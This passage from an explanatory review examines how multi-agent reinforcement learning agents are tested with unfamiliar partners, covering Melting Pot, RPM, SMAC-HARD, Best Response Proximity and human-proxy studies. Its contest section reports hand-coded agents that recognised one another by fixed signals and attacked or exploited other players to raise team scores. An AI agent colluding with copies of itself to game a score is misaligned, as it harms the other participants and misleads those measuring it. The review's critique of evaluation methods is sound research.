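The paper gives enough figures to recalculate the results without these partners. The population-trained agents then lose only about 10 points with other kinds of partner, the Fictitious Co-Play agents lose about 22, and the agents in the last row gain about 5. Most of the apparent contrast therefore comes from one difficult group of partners.

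Simmons and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also give a fairer comparison, using only kinds of partner that neither agent being compared had trained with. In that comparison, the agents trained with limited partners did about as well as the population-trained and Fictitious Co-Play agents, and beat the agents in the last row by 27.5 points.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a large set of tests with held-out players. Each test combines a game (its map and rules) with a background population of players trained in advance. Agents can practise the game without limit, but they meet the background players only in the test. The original version has 21 games and about 85 test scenarios.

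The background players are more varied than copies trained from different random seeds. The designers choose how a player should behave and train it with a reward for that behaviour. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, some players specialise in rock. The designers can also combine trained behaviours with simple code, as they did for a player that cleans a polluted river only when others are cleaning it.

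In some scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers visit them. In others, the tested agents are the visitors and may have to fit in with the conventions of the majority. A scenario's basic score is the average reward R of the tested agents, which leaves out the background players' rewards. To compare scenarios, Leibo and colleagues rescale it:

performance = (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

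The lowest and highest R come from all the agents compared on that scenario, including one that acts at random and an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario for up to a billion steps. If the lowest is 10 and the highest is 30, an agent that earns 20 has a performance of 0.5. If someone later adds an agent that earns 50, the first agent's performance drops to 0.25.

A performance of 1 is therefore the best result so far, not the best possible. The exploiter should come close to the best possible result, but it sometimes did worse than agents that had never met the background players. In King of the Hill, the background players were so strong that the exploiter had trouble learning anything against them.

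Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with three learning methods, both with and without shared rewards. Some agents did well in training but badly in the tests. In Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting stag, which brings a large reward only if both choose it, and hunting hare, which brings a smaller but safe reward. With two of the methods, agents that shared rewards did about as well in training as those that didn't, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could take advantage of them.

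Sharing rewards didn't always hurt. In Clean Up, the game with the polluted river, only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than random. In the two cooking games, no agent beat random play even in training, so the test scores from those games don't measure how well skills transfer to new partners.

Another test fills every position with copies of a single agent. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained with one method did well with their original group and in other scenarios, but badly with copies of themselves. They had learned specialised roles, much like the agents with favourite landmarks.

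A result on Melting Pot doesn't always involve unfamiliar players. *CoDreamer* (2024) states that it trains and evaluates agents only on the original games, without the test scenarios, because it studies cooperation rather than play with new partners.

### RPM's 402% improvement

*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used Melting Pot to test a way of adding variety to self-play. The method saves policies throughout training and sorts them into bins by the reward they earned. At the start of some games, it picks a bin at random for each player and then a policy from that bin. Without the bins, the many poor policies from early training would be chosen far too often.

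The method was tested on one scenario from each of six games, with a reported average improvement of up to about 402% over MAPPO, the learning method it was added to. Percentages like this are hard to interpret when the original score is low. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is a 400% improvement, and so is a rise from 10 to 50. Several of the comparison methods did poorly on these scenarios.

In a game where players had to choose the same colour, the program scored 0.76 with bins and 0.22 when it drew from all saved policies at random. But wider bins gave only 0.36 to 0.42, and Qiu and colleagues say it takes several attempts to find the right width. They compared widths on the test scenarios. If they also chose the width that way, the final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the test players influenced the design.

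Using only one scenario per game is also a limitation. In the Stag Hunt scenario, the tested agent meets seven players that have all learned to hunt stag. An agent that always hunts stag would do just as well as one that works out what its partners are doing. Testing the agent with hare hunters too would show which kind it is.

### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, describes a 2023 contest in which teams submitted agents for four of the games. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, teams could practise on 22 scenarios, and the organisers used 51 new ones for the final ranking. The new scenarios came from the same distribution as the practice ones but differed in features such as the number of unfamiliar players and the mix of behaviours. Teams could therefore prepare for the general kinds of player their agents would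 meet. For ten days, they could also adjust their agents using scores from a small sample of the final scenarios.

One of the top six teams used hand-written rules for every game instead of a trained policy. In a game about claiming territory, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a background player and tried to attack it when they could reach it. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall before dividing the work.

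Signals like these can raise a team's score without making its agents any better at cooperating with strangers. The score counted only the submitted agents' rewards, so a team could gain if its agents recognised one another and exploited everyone else. The appendix describes one case where such coordination had antisocial results, and it supports also measuring how the background players fare.

The contest data also suggest that an average score is a poor guide to performance in individual scenarios. The organisers tried to predict how eight submissions would do on scenarios left out of the calculation. Predictions based on each submission's average had a typical error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that also used the game and the type of scenario had an error of about 0.11. Whether the agents were visitors was among the most useful predictors.

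*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a later contest that tested language-model agents the same way.

### Predicting when varied partners will help

Training with varied partners takes more computing, so it would be useful to predict where it is worthwhile. Chen and colleagues tested whether their Level of Influence, which measures how much one player's policy affects the other's reward, could be used for this. They used four two-player games from Melting Pot, with four maps for each.

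On every map, they compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained in populations of three and five. In Stag Hunt, for example, the map with the highest influence (1.43) had an average gain of 8.1 points per increase in population size. The map with the lowest influence (1.06) had a gain of 2.0. Across the maps of each game, the correlation between influence and gain was:

| Game | Correlation |
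|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.94 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.87 |
| Pure Coordination | 0.86 |

These correlations are high, but each comes from only four maps. With so few maps, a correlation at least as strong as 0.86, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Four strong positive correlations are less likely to occur by chance. The four test partners were also less varied than they could have been, since all were saved versions from a single self-play run.

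Chen and colleagues then used the measure to divide 120 million training steps among the maps of each game. This did significantly better than an equal division in three of the four games, though not in Prisoner's Dilemma. Calculating the influence took another 30 million steps, which they left out of the comparison. An estimate that took only 10 million steps gave similar results. The measure can only compare maps of the same game, because different games have different reward scales.

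### SMAC-HARD and the scripted opponent

In team battles, the opponent can be too predictable to test much. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that StarCraft II's built-in AI controls the enemy in the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. *SMAClite* (2023) questions this because the enemy units behaved so simply. It reports a test on three maps that changed the AI's difficulty setting while keeping the random seed the same. Agents acting at random earned the same rewards at every difficulty level, to at least ten decimal places.

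After also removing the AI player, the researchers concluded that it never gives the enemy units orders. The units follow a single command in the map file, which tells them to advance towards a certain point and attack whatever they meet. A team that wins every battle on such a map may therefore have learned to beat only this plan.

SMAC-HARD, released by Deng and colleagues in 2024, replaces this opponent with several. According to *MARPO* (2025), the benchmark mixes scripted strategies, switches between them at random and supports self-play. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the mixed opponents on three maps, including a version of 2s3z.

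A test with mixed opponents may not include any unfamiliar ones. If a team trains against the whole mixture, it has already met every opponent in the test, and the difficulty is not knowing which one it faces. *SLICR* (2026) goes further by keeping some opponents out of training and using them for testing. The opponents can be scripts, frozen teams trained in advance, or the built-in AI at three difficulty levels. Given what happened on the original maps, it would be wise to check that the three levels behave differently.

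A lower win rate on SMAC-HARD than on the original maps could mean the new opponents are stronger or that the team has trouble telling them apart. Training another team against just one of the opponents would help distinguish these explanations.

### A fair benchmark for each partner

Averaging scores over partners gives the most weight to partners who can score highly. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) criticises this practice and proposes Best Response Proximity, which compares an agent's score with that of an approximate best response to the same partner. The metric then combines these comparisons across all partners, for example by taking the mean or median.

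Suppose two agents each play with a beginner and an expert. The numbers are invented, and each percentage is an agent's score as a share of the best response's score.

| | With the beginner | With the expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 20 | 200 | 110 |
| Agent X | 10 (50%) | 190 (95%) | 100 (72.5%) |
| Agent Y | 20 (100%) | 170 (85%) | 95 (92.5%) |

X has the higher average score, but Y comes closer to the best possible score with each partner. Which agent is better depends on who will use it, and X's average is misleading if most users will be beginners.

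The method works only if the approximate best response is good, because a weak one sets the benchmark too low and makes every agent look better than it should. Some of Melting Pot's exploiters, for example, did worse than agents that had never practiced on the scenario.

*ZSC-Eval* also recommends reporting confidence intervals and the range of the middle half of the scores, because two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how well they play with individual partners. In the spacecraft game, scores varied by more than 100 points across the human-limited partners, compared with 7 to 29 points for the other kinds.

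### Whether the rankings hold with people

Testing with human proxies costs less than testing with people and gives repeatable results, but proxies can only imitate the play in their training data. They also don't learn during a game, which may be why Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents did worse with the proxy than with people. Testing with a proxy can also favour agents trained with a similar imitation model, even when the two models learned from different recordings.

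If a proxy is public, researchers may end up tuning their agents to it. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025) tries to prevent this in Hanabi. The organisers trained proxies on human games and run them on their own system instead of releasing them.

The evidence on whether rankings carry over to people is limited and mixed. In Kang and colleagues' tests, state blocking was the best method with people. It also came first with the proxy in all five kitchens and in most of the cross-play tests. But cross-play ranked E3T and Fictitious Co-Play in the opposite order from the tests with people. Cross-play seems more reliable for identifying a clear winner than for ranking the other methods.

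Simmons and colleagues plan to test this directly. They first checked whether their limited partners play like people. They had 20 people play the spacecraft game alone and compared 22 features of their play with that of the agents. On a measure where 0 means identical, the limited agents were 4.12 from the people and ordinary agents were 7.41 from them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The limits made the agents play more like people, but they were still easy to tell from people. Because everyone played alone, the comparison doesn't show how people respond to a partner.

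In the planned study, 100 people will play 20 rounds with each of the four types of agent, plus 40 rounds alone. The researchers will use ten separately trained agents of each type so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. They had not run the study as of October 2026.

Even then, the study may be a weak test of cross-play. Averaged over all kinds of partner, three of the methods scored 250.8, 251.7 and 244.4, while the fourth, which trains agents with a single partner, scored 227.7. The only clear prediction from these scores is that the fourth method will do worst. If people rank the other three differently, that would be little evidence against cross-play.

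Live trials have their own problems. People improve with practice, so a partner they meet late may look better than one they meet early, unless the order varies. Results from a short trial with beginners may not apply to experienced players. In a public test such as OpenAI's Arena, players choose whether to take part.

### Checklist for a claimed result

- Find out where the test players came from. "Unseen" may mean only a different random seed.
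- Check whether the researchers used scores with those players to choose settings or decide when to stop training.
- Count independent training runs, both of the agent and of its partners. Ten saved versions from one run are not ten strangers.
- Look for the score that a policy trained for each test player achieves. Without it, a low score may only mean that the partner is weak or the opponent strong.
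- Be wary of large percentage gains over a low starting score, and of comparisons in which the agents met different partners.
- Look at the results for individual players, especially the worst ones, as well as the average.
- In a team game, ask whether the agent could have won through its own skill, or by recognising copies of itself.
- If the claim is about people, look for a test with people. A good score with a proxy is a reason to run one.
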